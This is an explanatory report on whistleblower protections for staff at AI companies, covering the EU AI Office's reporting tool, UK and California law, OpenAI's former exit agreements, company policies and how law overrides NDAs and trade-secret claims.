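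The AI Office opened an online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The office could not do much with the reports at first because it could not yet enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the start of that enforcement power to 2 August 2026 and the office's first formal requests for information to 24 August.

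The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is for people with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose models or other AI systems that the AI Office supervises. These people include employees, contractors, shareholders and managers. According to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, reports can cover prohibited practices, transparency, high-risk systems and the duties that apply to general-purpose models.

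A reporter can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. She can follow her report's progress and answer questions through the tool's secure inbox without revealing her name. According to eucrim, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells her within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

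If a company identifies an anonymous reporter and punishes her, the Directive protects her as if she had given her name. To stay anonymous, she needs to choose the right form, because the AI Office also runs a complaints tool for the public, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires people to identify themselves.

In 2025, Koivula and Koch expected reports to national authorities to get the strongest protection. The Directive gives people who report to an EU body the same protection as those who report to a national one, so any difference would come from how national courts apply it. The 2026 amendments make the AI Office solely responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. An employee can therefore usually report a concern about a chatbot to the same office as a concern about the model behind it.

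The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures for its use. Each year, member states must send the Commission any statistics they have on reports to their national authorities, but this duty does not apply to the AI Office.

### Staff outside the EU

Most people who work on frontier models are in the United States. The AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, so an engineer in San Francisco could easily know of an infringement. She also seems eligible to use the AI Office's tool, since she has a professional connection to the company.

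Her protection is much more doubtful. Koivula and Koch write that EU law must govern the professional relationship for the Directive to apply. In their view, people meet this condition if they work in the EU under a foreign contract or elsewhere under an EU contract, whatever their citizenship. But they cite no court decisions, and the Directive has no article on its territorial reach.

An engineer who works in California under a Californian contract meets neither description. Section 1102.5 would not protect her either, because it covers violations of American rules, not of the AI Act. SB 53 does not list the AI Office among the bodies that can receive a report. She would be safer if the same conduct also broke an American rule and she reported it to an American authority too, but the company might still try to punish her for the report to the AI Office.

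This gap may also weaken the AI Office. When its officials inspect a company's AI systems under the 2026 amendments, they can enter only premises in the EU. People in California have much of the information the officials would want, and the Directive probably does not protect them.

### UK law and dangers that break no rule

UK whistleblower law is in Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996. Parliament added it in 1998, after inquiries into several disasters found that staff had known of the danger. In one, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people.

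Under section 43B, a worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show a listed kind of wrongdoing or danger. The list includes crimes, breaches of any legal obligation, and past, present or likely danger to "the health or safety of any individual". That individual can be a stranger, so the clause covers much more than accidents at work. All three of the engineer's reports could qualify, including the one about the lawful release. Unlike SB 53, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths and applies whether or not she works on safety.

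The Act generally applies to people who work in Great Britain, even if their employer's parent company is American. This matters for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The danger can be abroad, so the Act could cover a tester in London who reports a model that threatens hospitals in Ohio.

The word "likely" in the Act may leave some warnings about AI risks unprotected. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about a breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. A tester who thinks a model has a 5% chance of helping someone cause a catastrophe would fall well short of that threshold. Her best argument is that the Act requires danger to be likely, not injury, and that a 5% chance of catastrophe already puts people in danger. A tribunal might accept this, but she would be taking a risk by relying on it.

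Part IVA covers fewer people than the Directive. It protects "workers", including employees, agency staff and many contractors who do the work themselves, and covers retaliation after they leave. It does not usually protect volunteers or people who run their own businesses. In *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025), the Court of Appeal confirmed that it does not protect ordinary job applicants either.

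Reporting outside the company is also harder. A worker needs only a reasonable belief to report to her employer, although most British companies have no legal duty to set up a reporting channel. To report to a regulator, she must choose a "prescribed person", a body the government has listed for particular subjects. She must reasonably believe that the matter falls within its remit and that her allegation is substantially true.

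Britain has no general AI regulator, so it is not obvious which body she should report to. The Health and Safety Executive can receive reports about risks to the public from work activities. Read literally, that might include the release of a model, but the Executive is used to dealing with factories and building sites. The UK AI Security Institute has the expertise to understand her report, but it is a research body and may not count as a prescribed person. The government could add it by order, without a new Act of Parliament. In 2025 the government used such an order to let people report sanctions breaches to more government departments.

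A London worker who reports a breach of the AI Act to the EU's AI Office has weaker protection than a colleague in Paris. UK law can protect workers who report breaches of foreign law, but the AI Office is not a prescribed person, so she would have to meet the stricter conditions for reports to others outside the company.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the subjects that a worker can report, effective April 2026. It did not extend protection to job applicants or give AI staff a regulator to report to.

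## What do AI companies' confidentiality agreements forbid?

AI companies forbid their staff to reveal technical and commercial secrets. Some have also forbidden staff to criticise the company even after they leave, and some older contracts ban criticism for life. Most leading American developers now tell staff they can report concerns to the authorities, but still restrict what staff can tell the public.

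### From hiring to leaving

An engineer who joins an AI company usually signs a confidentiality agreement before she starts work. It covers what she learns there, such as training methods and unreleased products, and normally still applies after she leaves. OpenAI (2026) writes in a statement on its whistleblowing policy that its agreements forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. If an engineer breaks her agreement, the company can dismiss her, sue her for damages or ask a court to order her to stop.

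She also has to follow the company's internal rules on handling information. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists several kinds of misconduct, including leaking to the media, taking documents outside the company's IT system "unless protected by law", and using unauthorised communication channels. Engineers who moved a conversation about a worrying test result to a private messaging app might break the rule on channels. The usual penalty is discipline, which a company can impose much faster than it can win a lawsuit. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company parted with three employees in 2026 after they allegedly shared sensitive details with an outside testing group.

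Much of an employee's pay may be in equity, which has its own terms. Shares and options usually vest in stages over several years, and she would expect to keep vested equity just as she keeps last year's salary. If the terms let the company cancel vested equity, she could lose several years' pay at once.

When an employee leaves, the company may offer her an exit agreement. Normally the company pays her extra money in return for promises, such as a promise not to sue. If she refuses, she loses only that extra money.

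### OpenAI's exit agreements

*Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, describes OpenAI's exit agreements. People who signed could never publicly criticise OpenAI, do anything that might harm its finances or reputation, or even mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned. OpenAI seems to have made this threat since 2017. The ban on mentioning the agreement helped keep it hidden, because people who had signed could not warn colleagues who were about to leave.

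Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, refused to sign. He announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum, and wrote there on 11 May that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote that he "wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future". Refusing preserved his right to give opinions, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing secrets.

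On 17 May Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation into the agreements, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the provisions that allowed cancellation, but Vox reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved them. OpenAI then told former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and to release former staff from existing ones, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

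By OpenAI's account, nobody had lost vested equity. But the threat could silence people even if the company never carried it out. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, while only five had publicly confirmed their release.

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, list three of their allegations about the company's agreements:

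- The non-disparagement clauses were too onerous.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that federal law offers whistleblowers.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.

The complaint relied on an SEC rule that forbids companies to stop people from reporting possible violations to the agency. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, one whistleblower told the Washington Post that the contracts signalled that the company did not want employees "talking to federal regulators". The complaint also argued that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that this argument would not work against a company that had made no such commitments.

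Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements that month, and Senator Grassley wrote in August. AIWI reports that nobody has disclosed whether the SEC took any action.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind, where one of them, Neel Nanda, still did. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. Three prominent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. It asked AI companies to make four commitments:

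1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
2. Create an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. Support a culture of open criticism.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline it had opened that April. It also held question-and-answer sessions with the board and office hours with its leaders, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Google did not respond to journalists' requests for comment. Anthropic, where none of the signatories then worked, faced questions about its severance agreements in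 July. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, answered that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

OpenAI had therefore already granted most of the letter's request on criticism. Its hotline only partly met the request for anonymous reporting, because reports went to the company's own staff and not to a regulator or an independent body. It has not fully accepted the request on public disclosure. Its current policy mentions protection for employees who go to the media only in an appendix for staff in the EU, where the law requires that protection in some cases.

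### Company policies in 2026

Only two of the five leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have a public whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, scored companies on 29 criteria, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The table gives some of its scores, out of 10.

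| Company | Public whistleblowing policy? | Overall quality | Exceptions to NDAs and non-disparagement agreements | Protection for going to the media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 | 9 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 5.6 | 9 | 10 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| Meta | No | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The institute gave a zero wherever it had no information, so a low score can reflect secrecy as well as a weak policy. Some scores are also debatable. OpenAI received a zero on whether investigators and anonymous reporters can write to each other, although, according to its policy, the Integrity Line allows this.

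OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy lets staff raise any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, a far wider range of harms than the catastrophic risks covered by SB 53. The engineer's report about the lawful release of a dangerous model would qualify. She could also take it to an outside authority, including Congress or the California Attorney General, without telling OpenAI.

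OpenAI's internal process for handling safety concerns is less impressive. The company aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. Its review of a safety concern is meant to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. Such a review may suit an honest disagreement between engineers but would not suit a case in which the right people had the information and ignored it.

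Anthropic's public policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks. AIWI notes that the public policy is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that a separate internal policy covers breaches of the law and of other company rules. Outsiders can therefore check how Anthropic would treat a report that it had skipped a promised test, but not a report of bribery.

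The other three companies publish less:

- **Google DeepMind** relies in public on Google's code of conduct, which lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation.
- **Meta** makes its whistleblower policy available only to staff and summarises it in its code of conduct. It is also developing a procedure for reports of catastrophic risk.
- **xAI** has said that staff can tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked why its policy was private, xAI answered that it applied only to its own employees.

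xAI's answer is a poor reason for secrecy, since any company's policy is mainly for the people who work there. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign for publication, argues that these policies contain no trade secrets, so companies lose nothing by publishing them.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier companies, while the Future of Life Institute puts Anthropic slightly ahead. This difference matters less than the fact that none of the five companies publishes figures on how many reports it receives or what happens to the people who make them. AIWI also warns that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding.

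### Policies and contracts can conflict

Staff may not feel free to speak even when their company's policy scores well. In November 2026, Google DeepMind employees in London protested against a contract clause that imposed a lifelong ban on criticising the company. Most had signed it when they were hired, according to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report. Dozens had discussed the clause in a dedicated group, and one thought it was mainly meant to intimidate them, though it is unclear whether Google could enforce it. Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new staff, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The protesters want it to change the old contracts too.

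Four months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had given Google 9 out of 10 for exempting safety reports from such clauses. Both can be true, because a company can ban criticism in a contract and exempt safety reports in a policy. But the exemption helps only people who know about it, and the institute gave Google 2 out of 10 for how easily staff can find its policy.

Meta has gone further and enforced a non-disparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir, and Meta claimed that she had broken the agreement she signed on leaving. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. An AI researcher at Meta who is considering whether to speak out has probably heard of her case, although it is not about AI safety.

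Some staff also believe that their agreements forbid more than they do. Wilson and colleagues quote one AI employee who said in an anonymous survey that using government channels "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed". A few quotations cannot show how common this belief is. But a company that wants staff to know they can contact a regulator could easily say so in the agreement.

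### Which restrictions are justified?

AI companies have a strong reason to protect their expensive research from theft, and OpenAI also cites the technology's importance to US national security. These reasons justify strict rules against revealing weights, code or training methods, but not silence about every safety result. Wilson and colleagues argue that a finding of substantial risk may not be a trade secret even if the testing process is. The engineer could tell a regulator that a model can help attack a power grid without explaining how the company trained it.

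Wilson and colleagues also know of few whistleblowers who have revealed trade secrets. This is somewhat reassuring, but people may have kept quiet partly because they feared a lawsuit, so we can't infer from it what would happen if companies had no confidentiality agreements.

Some findings, such as those that could help someone make a biological weapon, are too dangerous to publish. But that danger does not justify withholding them from a public authority that can store them securely.

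Companies also need frank internal discussion. Engineers may be less willing to admit a mistake in writing if they expect the press to publish their messages, and a company that discourages written criticism will take longer to find problems. This is a good reason to keep colleagues' remarks and early drafts private, but a much weaker reason to hide a final test result from a regulator.

None of these reasons supports a general ban on criticism, because such a ban covers even public information. A company can already sue over damaging falsehoods under defamation law. A non-disparagement agreement is easiest to defend in a settlement where both sides take legal advice and promise to stop attacking each other, which is roughly the exception that OpenAI kept. Even then, both sides should remain free to report a danger. A lifelong ban in a hiring contract is harder to defend. A threat to cancel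 vested equity is even harder to defend, because the employee gets nothing new in return for her silence.

The other terms in the complaint against OpenAI have even less to do with secrecy. Making an employee give up a whistleblower reward protects no information. Making her get consent before contacting a regulator might help the company protect sensitive files, but it also lets the company find out who is about to report it. The ban on mentioning the exit agreement keeps the size of a severance payment private, which a company may reasonably want, but the company could do that without hiding that it has banned someone from criticising it.

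OpenAI's arrangements with outside testers show that a company can protect secrets without controlling every conclusion. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers need its approval to publish results of tests done before a model's release. When the evaluator METR published such results, OpenAI removed some confidential details, but METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone at OpenAI's request. A similar review could work for a former employee who wants to publish an article, as long as the company could remove only genuine secrets. It would not suit a report to a regulator, because the company would learn of the report in advance.

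Rules against taking documents are the hardest to judge. A regulator can act more easily on a test record than on an engineer's memory of it, but a company cannot let every employee decide which files to take home. Under OpenAI's exception for documents "protected by law", the engineer has to work out which documents qualify before she copies anything.

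## When does the law override a confidentiality agreement or a trade secret?

The law usually overrides a confidentiality agreement when an employee confidentially reports a suspected breach of the law to a public authority. It does so less reliably when she reports a danger that involves no breach of the law. Article 33 mentions neither contracts nor trade secrets, so the answer depends on national law.

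UNODC's 2015 resource guide notes that employees can face a conflict between reporting wrongdoing and a duty of confidentiality. Resolution 10/8's clause on NDAs covers only reports of corruption and applies only "in accordance with domestic legislation". Grasso considers the resolution less robust than the EU's Whistleblower Directive.

Some countries' whistleblower laws override agreements that restrict reporting. According to the 2015 guide, New Zealand amended its law in 2009 so that it applies whatever an agreement says. South Korea's 2011 law invalidates any term in an employment agreement or supply contract that restricts public interest whistleblowing. Supply contracts matter for AI because outside testing firms work under them.

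UNODC's 2025 toolkit includes a model clause under which a whistleblower is not liable for breaking a contractual duty of confidentiality if the disclosure was necessary to report the wrongdoing. Employers could not adopt or enforce an agreement that "limits, discourages, or conditions" reports. The word "conditions" would rule out a term that requires staff to get the company's consent before reporting, as OpenAI's agreements allegedly did. Courts could also dismiss an abusive lawsuit early, which would help employees who can't afford a long case.

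### Reports to the SEC

Under the SEC's Rule 21F-17, nobody may take "any action to impede" a person who wants to tell the agency directly about a suspected breach of securities law (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). A company that uses a confidentiality agreement to block such a report, or only threatens to, breaks the rule. Once an employee has contacted the agency, the rule also lets its staff talk to her without asking her company's lawyers for consent.

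A company can break the rule through the wording of a contract alone. The engineering company KBR had asked witnesses in internal investigations to sign a statement that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. According to Holland & Knight's *Overblown?* (2022), the SEC objected to the potential chilling effect and did not allege that KBR had deterred anyone from contacting the agency. In 2015 KBR settled and rewrote the agreement. Judging the wording alone is useful because an employee who keeps quiet leaves no evidence that a contract silenced her.

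The rule covers only securities violations, however, so like Sarbanes-Oxley it would not help the engineer with her report of the lawful release.

Enforcement is also uncertain. Only the SEC can bring an action for breach of the rule, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Expert Q&A*, although if a company sues an employee, she could still cite the rule in her defence. Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reports that the agency has lost hundreds of enforcement staff over two years. The division's director says his programme is about more than the number of cases it files.

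A company might also challenge the rule itself. Bishop, in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, calls it "outrageously broad". The statute behind the rule forbids retaliation but does not directly forbid companies to impede reports. The SEC answers that impeding reports would defeat the statute's purpose of encouraging them. This argument is reasonable, but in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Companies have tended to settle these cases instead of testing the rule in court.

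### The federal immunity for trade secrets

An employee who discloses a trade secret can face a civil lawsuit or, in serious cases, prosecution. The U.S. Code chapter that begins with *Economic espionage* sets a maximum of ten years in prison for stealing a trade secret, or fifteen if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. The ten-year offence requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner, so it is unlikely to cover an honest report to a regulator, and a civil lawsuit is the more realistic threat.

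The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added an immunity, in section 1833(b), from both kinds of liability under any federal or state trade secret law. The disclosure must meet three conditions:

1. The person makes it in confidence.
2. It goes to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney.
3. Its sole purpose is to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law".

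An employee can also include a trade secret in a court filing if she files it under seal. If she reports a suspected violation and then sues her employer for retaliation, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms.

The immunity covers any individual, including a contractor, who only has to suspect a violation. Before 2016, the government body that received a report had to have legal authority over the violation. The current text in the U.S. Code has no such condition, so an engineer who reports to the wrong American agency is still immune. But the officials must be American, so a report to the EU's AI Office does not qualify.

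Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, or have the contract refer to a policy that explains how to report violations. A company that does neither can still sue an employee it did not notify, but it cannot recover its legal fees or exemplary damages, the extra sum a court can add as punishment.

The immunity has two large gaps even when the company may have broken the law. It covers liability under trade secret law but does not mention breach of contract, so the company could try suing the employee over the NDA instead. It also does not stop the company from dismissing her. She would need other laws to protect her from a contract claim and from dismissal.

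The immunity also may not end a lawsuit quickly, so an employee may have to pay for months of litigation before it helps her. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents from its offices and given them to his lawyer. He asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the trade secret claim because of the immunity. The judge refused because the court did not yet have the facts to decide whether the employee had met the immunity's conditions.

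### California's limits on contracts

Under the enacted text of SB 53, as published on the legal website FindLaw, a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report the law protects. Protected reports include those about a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. The ban on enforcing such contracts should also cover agreements that employees signed before the law took effect in January 2026.

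An earlier version of SB 53, like section 1102.5, banned only a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented employees from reporting. LawAI found that this wording might not cover an NDA negotiated with an individual employee. SB 53 fixed this by also forbidding frontier developers to enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1102.5. But the clause does not mention enforcing such a contract, so it might not cover an NDA signed before the law took effect.

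Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, gives weaker protection where trade secrets are involved. It does not apply to an employer's actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secret information. If the engineer reports the false filing and attaches a description of a secret training method, federal law may protect her from a trade secret lawsuit, but California law may still let the company dismiss her.

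SB 53's own section has no such exception, so a covered employee who reports a violation of SB 53 is safer than a billing engineer who reports the same violation with the same documents but has to rely on section 1102.5. The covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order against the company while her case continues, and the judge has to consider the chilling effect on her colleagues.

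California limits non-disparagement agreements too, but mostly for other purposes. Section 12964.5 of its Government Code restricts agreements that would stop an employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 232.5*, employers also cannot make staff sign away the right to disclose their working conditions, though this rule does not permit staff to disclose trade secrets. Under the second rule, an engineer could complain publicly that her team works 80 hours a week, but neither rule clearly lets her say that the team's lawful product is dangerous.

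### When the danger is lawful

The narrow wording of the federal immunity leaves a gap in protection for employees who report dangers that break no law. Suppose a covered employee in California finds that her company's new model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. No law forbids the release, and the company has not lied about it. She sends the state's Attorney General a test record that includes a testing method the company keeps secret.

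SB 53 bars the company from firing her for this report or using her NDA to prevent it. But section 1833(b) protects only someone reporting a suspected violation of law, and she does not suspect one. On a literal reading, the company could bring a trade secret claim over a report it could not legally fire her for. Employees in New York and Illinois have the same problem, since their states' laws forbid retaliation for reporting dangers that break no law but cannot expand a federal immunity.

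She would have some good arguments in court. One is that the lawsuit is itself retaliation, which SB 53 forbids. This might defeat a claim under California law, but a state statute cannot cancel a company's right to sue under federal law. Against a federal claim, she could argue that she did not misappropriate anything. Misappropriation by an insider normally involves breaking a duty of secrecy, and SB 53 arguably means she had no duty to keep the information from the Attorney General. SB 53 is too new for either argument to be settled, and she would have to make them as a defendant.

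The gap reappears if the company fires her and she sues. The rule that lets a whistleblower use trade secrets in her own case applies only if she suffered retaliation for reporting a suspected violation of the law. If the rule doesn't cover her, she would need the court's permission to use the best evidence that the danger was real.

An employee can reduce the risk by reporting the test result and leaving out the secret method. She could also ask a lawyer whether the release breaks any law. If she has some reason to suspect it does, giving the lawyer the test record probably counts as "investigating" a violation. But presenting a report about danger as one about lawbreaking is risky, because her only purpose must be to report or investigate the violation.

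Congress could close the gap by extending the immunity to confidential reports of serious danger. Employees might then disclose more secrets for weaker reasons, because danger is vaguer than illegality, but the secrets would go only to officials and lawyers, in confidence, so competitors would not learn them. LawAI suggests that lawmakers who worry about trade secrets could protect only reports to a designated office that can handle them securely.

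### Rights that an employee cannot sign away

Some laws preserve an employee's rights whatever she has signed. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, no contract or condition of employment could waive or alter a whistleblower's rights. The Senate text also covers any agreement that would require her to go through arbitration or mediation first. Many American employers require arbitration, a private hearing before someone other than a judge. It is often confidential, so other employees may never learn how the company treated a colleague who reported a danger.

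Sarbanes-Oxley already has a similar clause, so employees of listed companies cannot sign away its protection or agree in advance to arbitrate claims under it. SB 53 has no clause on arbitration, and California would struggle to add one because federal law generally overrides state restrictions on arbitration agreements.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would only partly close the gap for dangers that break no law. It would protect an employee's report of such a danger only if the report was a "lawful act", and it contains no immunity for disclosing trade secrets. A company could argue that, without this immunity, a report disclosing a trade secret is unlawful and therefore unprotected. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for every protected disclosure, which would answer this argument.

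### When a court refuses to enforce an NDA

American judges can refuse to enforce a contract that conflicts with public policy. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a term is unenforceable if a public policy against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it.

This doctrine could help an employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule, because a public policy can exist even when the company has acted legally. An engineer in California could cite SB 53 as evidence that state policy favors reporting catastrophic risks. An engineer in a state without such a law would have a harder time finding a policy clear enough to persuade a judge.

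But judges' decisions are hard to predict, so the threat of a lawsuit can still deter an employee from reporting. The doctrine concerns contracts, so it does not settle a separate claim under trade secret law.

### The EU's single test

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers both NDAs and trade secrets. Under Article 21(2), a person who reports in accordance with the Directive does not violate any restriction on disclosing information and is not liable for the report, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Article 21(7) applies the same test in lawsuits, including those for defamation, breach of secrecy and disclosure of trade secrets, and lets her rely on her report to seek dismissal. Under Article 24, no agreement can waive or limit these rights, including an agreement to arbitrate future disputes.

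The word "necessary" limits how much an employee can disclose. An engineer in Paris who reports that a model lacks adequate safeguards could include the test results that show this. She would find it harder to justify sending all of the model's training code.

The Whistleblower Directive covers only breaches of EU law, but another EU law may protect employees who report dangerous but lawful conduct. Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive (2016) requires courts to reject a trade secret claim against someone who disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity". That person must have acted to protect the general public interest, so motive matters here, though it does not under the Whistleblower Directive. Article 5 lists misconduct and wrongdoing separately from illegal activity, so it probably covers some lawful conduct.

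A European engineer who reports a reckless but lawful release might therefore have a defence to a trade secret claim, but the Directive would not stop her company from dismissing her. A covered employee in California might be in the opposite position.

A voluntary promise offers some of the same protection. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain that companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise not to retaliate, expressly including by "legal action", against anyone who gives competent authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information. The promise applies even if the company has not broken a law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the relevant chapter, but Meta has not. An employee may not be able to enforce the promise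 herself, because the companies made it as part of their dealings with the regulator.

### The UK's rule on contracts

Section 43J of the UK's Employment Rights Act voids any part of an agreement between a worker and her employer that "purports to preclude the worker from making a protected disclosure". It applies to employment contracts, separate NDAs and settlements. A protected disclosure can be about a danger that breaks no rule, so a tester in London can report a dangerous but lawful release to her employer or a suitable regulator, even if her NDA forbids it.

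Section 43J cancels only the part of an agreement that blocks a protected disclosure. Some Google DeepMind contracts contain a lifelong ban on criticism. That ban cannot stop an employee from making a protected disclosure, but section 43J does not give the employees who protested against the ban a general right to criticise Google in public.

Section 43J does not mention trade secrets or breach of confidence, which a company can sometimes claim without a contract. UK judges have developed a public interest defence for these cases. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1985), two former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines for the police gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal allowed the newspaper to publish because an inaccurate machine could lead to wrongful convictions. It held that the defence did not require misconduct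 by the company. The case is a helpful precedent for someone who reports a dangerous but lawful AI model, though judges weigh the public interest case by case.

### Copying documents

A right to report information does not always include a right to copy the file that contains it. Section 1833(b) covers disclosing a trade secret but does not authorise "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means".

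American courts look closely at how much an employee took and why. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee who suspected her company of defrauding the government copied almost 11 gigabytes of files, or tens of thousands of pages, including trade secrets and messages to and from the company's lawyers. The company sued her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, and the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against her. The judges saw some merit in an exception for whistleblowers but did not decide whether to adopt one, because it would not have covered such indiscriminate copying anyway.

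In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), another appeals court listed the factors it would consider when an employee hands over confidential documents, including how she obtained them, who received them, how relevant they were, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking company policy. That case was about unequal pay, but an AI engineer's lawyer would ask much the same questions. A single test record that the engineer used in her own work and gave only to a regulator would be much easier to defend than a copy of the team's shared drive.

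EU law gives reporters more protection. Under Article 21(3) of the Whistleblower Directive, a reporter is not liable for how she acquired the information unless acquiring it was a crime in its own right, such as hacking. According to the preamble, she can copy documents she has lawful access to, or remove them from the premises, even if her contract forbids it. UNODC's model clause includes the same rule.

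UK law protects an employee's report of a problem but not necessarily what the employee does to prove it. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher believed that his school's computer system was insecure and broke into it to show this. The school disciplined him, and the Court of Appeal ruled that it had done so because of the break-in and not because he reported the flaw, so he had no protection. A worker at an AI company who got around access controls to prove that model weights were easy to steal could lose for the same reason.

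An employee who is unsure can write down a file's name, location and date instead of copying it. A regulator with the power to demand records can then ask for that specific file, but the company may have deleted or changed the file by then.

### Classified and privileged material

None of these rules lets an employee give classified information to whomever she likes. Some AI companies work for defence and intelligence agencies, and their staff may hold security clearances. In the United States, staff with clearances generally have to report such information through an authorised channel, such as an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or a congressional intelligence committee. The EU's Directive leaves the rules on classified information unchanged. UK law does not protect a disclosure if making it is a crime, as it can be under the Official Secrets Acts.

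The US Atomic Energy Act could affect AI testers who have never worked for the government, because it defines restricted nuclear data by its subject. Information about designing a nuclear weapon may be restricted even if a private company's model produced it. A tester who obtained such information from a model should get legal advice before sending it to anyone, including most government offices.

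Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer. Rule 21F-17 makes an exception for certain agreements about legal representation, and section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who violates lawyer-client privilege. UK law excludes from protection privileged information that a worker received in the course of obtaining legal advice, and the EU's Directive does not affect national rules on privilege. The engineer should therefore not forward an email in which the company's lawyer assesses whether the release is legal. She can still report the test results, because sending facts to a lawyer does not make them privileged.

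| Type of restriction | Overriding rule | What stays forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement, for reports to the SEC | Rule 21F-17 | Reports unrelated to securities law; some information from legal representation |
| US trade secret claim | Section 1833(b) | Public disclosure; probably reports of lawful dangers |
| Contract with a frontier developer in California | SB 53, for covered employees | Reports to anyone not on the law's list |
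| Agreement to waive rights or arbitrate | Sarbanes-Oxley; the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it | Depends on what each law protects |
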